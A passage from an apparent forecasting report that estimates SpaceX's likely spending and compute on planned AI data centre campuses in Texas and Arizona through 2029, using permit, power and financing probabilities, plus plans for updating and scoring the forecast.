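**The Arizona permit: 90 per cent.** The planning commission can ignore its staff's recommendation to approve the data centre, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions* (2026). Appeals would go to the county supervisors, who don't look hostile to the project. Tucson Daily Brief's *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter* (2026) reports that they rejected the state attorney general's request for a delay. Local opposition is strong, and voters elsewhere sided against data centres in 37 of 38 local ballots in November, but residents don't vote on this permit.

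This forecast puts Arizona's power at 80 per cent. SpaceX has only a proposed agreement with two local electricity cooperatives, and the state regulator must approve it. The cooperatives must also confirm that power is available before each phase connects. Davis reports in *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says* that the campus would eventually need new transmission lines.

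**The Texas freeze (90 per cent).** The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to freeze data centre approvals until lawmakers pass new protections. The project already has its air permit, so a freeze on new approvals may not stop it.

The estimated probability of finance is 90 per cent for both sites. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter AI revenue of $7.6 billion. SpaceX had forecast third-quarter capex very similar to the previous quarter's $18.4 billion, and it spent $19.6 billion. It forecast $35–40 billion for the fourth quarter. At the forecast rate, $74 billion is about six months of spending.

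But SpaceX has other uses for the same cash. It should begin building its $100 billion Louisiana spaceport in 2027, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX Launches New Era of Commercial Spaceflight with $100 Billion Louisiana Campus*. It is also planning a Texas chip factory, which Manufacturing Dive puts at $55–119 billion in total. *Texas lands $17B SpaceX plant to bolster chip production* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost of the plant that SpaceX confirmed in August at nearly $17 billion. In August, Cape Fear Advisors counted about $430 billion of commitments through 2030 against about $75 billion of available cash. Customers can also cancel their computing leases with 90 days' notice.

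Multiplying these chances gives 81 per cent for Texas (0.9 × 0.9) and 65 per cent for Arizona (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). Musk applies a similar discount to his own plans. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reports that his listed projects total 20 GW but that he expects about 15 GW, or 75 per cent, on time.

| Input | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|
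| Texas turbines | 750 MW | Measured (air permit) |
| Arizona phase | 1.5 GW | Measured (county application) |
| Total power per unit of IT power | 1.3 | Borrowed |
| Cost per GW of IT power | $12bn site, $26bn computers | Borrowed |
| Time to first GW in Arizona | 2–2.5 years | Borrowed |
| Growth in compute | 2.5-fold a year | Borrowed |
| Arizona start date | September 2027 | Judged |
| Texas progress by end of 2027 | Buildings done, half the computers in | Judged |
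| The four chances above | 80–90% each | Judged |

The cost per gigawatt is uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors put SpaceX's own cost at $22.5–34.5 billion, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use $50 billion. A different cost would change the dollar figures but not the compute estimate, which is based on the sites' power.

### The forecast

The middle figures multiply each site's spending by its chance of going ahead:

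*End of 2027: (14.5 × 0.81) + (3.5 × 0.65) = $14 billion*

*End of 2029: (22 × 0.81) + (34 × 0.65) = $40 billion*

This treats a stalled site as costing nothing, which is slightly too harsh.

The low and high figures are judgment-based estimates, with roughly a one in ten chance that the outcome falls below the low figure and the same chance that it exceeds the high one. In the low case for 2027, SpaceX has built half of the Texas site and nothing in Arizona. In the high case, Texas is complete and the first Arizona phase has its buildings but no computers. In the low case for 2029, Texas is complete and Arizona is blocked. In the high case, Texas, the first Arizona phase and half of the second are complete, which would take spending above the headline figure.

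| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spent by end of 2027** | $3.5bn | $14bn | $36bn |
| IT power running | None | 0.23 GW | 0.58 GW |
| H100-equivalents | None | 0.7 million | 1.7 million |
| Delay, these campuses alone | Nothing running | 14 months | 3 months |
| Delay, SpaceX's whole fleet | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | Days |
| **Spent by end of 2029** | $22bn | $40bn | $88bn |
| IT power running | 0.58 GW | 0.97 GW | 2.3 GW |
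| H100-equivalents | 1.7 million | 2.8 million | 6.7 million |
| Delay, these campuses alone | 16 months | 9 months | None |
| Delay, SpaceX's whole fleet | 6 weeks | 1 month | None |

The chip numbers use Epoch AI's estimate that Stargate's seven American sites could power the equivalent of 20 million H100s, or about 2.9 million per gigawatt of IT power. This estimate assumes fairly new chips, so the 2027 numbers may be too high.

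The delays are again based on compute growing 2.5-fold a year. In the middle case for 2029, the campuses have 0.97 GW, half the planned 1.95 GW, which means a nine-month delay. The plan for 2027 is 0.7 GW, which is what SpaceX could buy by then if it spent the $74 billion at an even pace.

A developer with no other compute would be delayed by nine months. SpaceX is aiming for 13 GW, so missing about 1 GW would leave it with 92 per cent of its plan and a delay of about a month. If the whole fleet reaches only 5 GW, losing the same gigawatt would mean a delay of about three months. Most of the delay would fall on customers, since Musk expects only about 10 per cent of SpaceX's compute to train Grok, its own AI model.

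### What should change the forecast

Four events in the coming months should change the middle figure for 2029. Before each one, the forecaster writes down how it would change the relevant probability and recalculates the figure.

| Event | Chance now | After good news | After bad news | Change in the $40bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona permit vote, 9 December | 90% | 95% | 50% | +$1bn or −$10bn |
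| State regulator rules on Arizona's power deal | 80% | 100% | 20% | +$6bn or −$17bn |
| Texas lawmakers act on data centres | 90% | 100% | 30% | +$2bn or −$12bn |
| SpaceX reports fourth-quarter capex | 90% | 95% | 60% | +$2bn or −$13bn |

If the commission refuses the permit, the chance that Arizona goes ahead falls from 65 to 36 per cent (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). That 29-point drop cuts the forecast by about $10 billion (0.29 × $34 billion). Approval adds only about $1 billion, because the forecast already assumes it is likely. Capex news is good if SpaceX spends the $35–40 billion it forecast, and bad if it spends less than $25 billion.

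On 9 December, the city commission of Starbase, Texas, will vote on a ten-year property tax break, but the result should hardly matter. Giella notes that two of the three commissioners work for SpaceX. Cameron County has already voted 3–2 against pursuing a similar break, and SpaceX hasn't cancelled the project.

### Mistakes that would have changed the answer most

Treating the headline as yearly spending would put $74 billion into 2027, about five times the middle forecast.

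Using the Chinese guidance funds' record is a less obvious mistake. Their 43 per cent would give $32 billion here, which is close to $40 billion only by luck, because the funds lacked investors, whereas SpaceX's main obstacles are permits and power. An analyst using the funds' ratio would have no reason to change the forecast after a permit vote and could not predict spending above the pledged amount. Using the funds' 2–7 per cent for AI alone would give only $1.5–5 billion.

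The compute forecast changes most if an analyst counts a permit as a finished building. Treating approval on 9 December as a completed 6 GW campus would add 4.6 GW of IT power to the 2029 forecast, about nine times the 0.5 GW that Arizona contributes to the middle figure. Cleanview reports that construction began at Stargate's New Mexico campus in September 2025 but no walls had gone up by April 2026. In Arizona, SpaceX must still sign a contract with the county and obtain land-clearing and building permits after the vote.

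### Scoring and reporting it

SpaceX reports capex for the whole company, so its accounts probably won't show spending at each site. The forecaster should therefore write down a substitute measure now, counting $38 billion for each gigawatt of IT power that is running and $12 billion for each gigawatt of finished buildings without computers. Satellite images, building permits and the cooperatives' letters for each phase should show how many gigawatts to count. Using today's prices throughout prevents higher chip prices from making a small campus look like a large one.

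Suppose that at the end of 2029 Texas is complete and Arizona has finished the first phase's buildings, with computers in half of them. This method puts SpaceX's spending at $51 billion ($22 billion + $14 billion + $15 billion). The middle forecast would be off by $11 billion and the headline figure by $23 billion, so the forecast would have improved on the headline.

The range needs its own score, because a range of zero to $1 trillion would always contain the result. For an 80 per cent range, the interval score is the width of the range plus ten times any amount by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The 2029 range is $66 billion wide, so it scores 66 if the result falls inside it and 136 if SpaceX spends only $15 billion, which is $7 billion below the range.

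The forecaster can score the permit prediction much sooner. The chances in the table imply a probability of about 89 per cent that the commission will approve the permit. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), would be 0.01 after approval and 0.79 after refusal, compared with 0.25 for a 50 per cent forecast. If the commission postpones the vote, the question stays open. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the same method needs testing on perhaps 20 or 30 pledges.

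A report should give the forecast before the headline figure: "SpaceX will probably spend about $40 billion on two AI campuses by the end of 2029, and the plausible range is $22–88 billion. It has announced more than $74 billion." A spreadsheet should list the $74 billion, with the date, in a column labelled "announced", and that column should never be added to a spending column.
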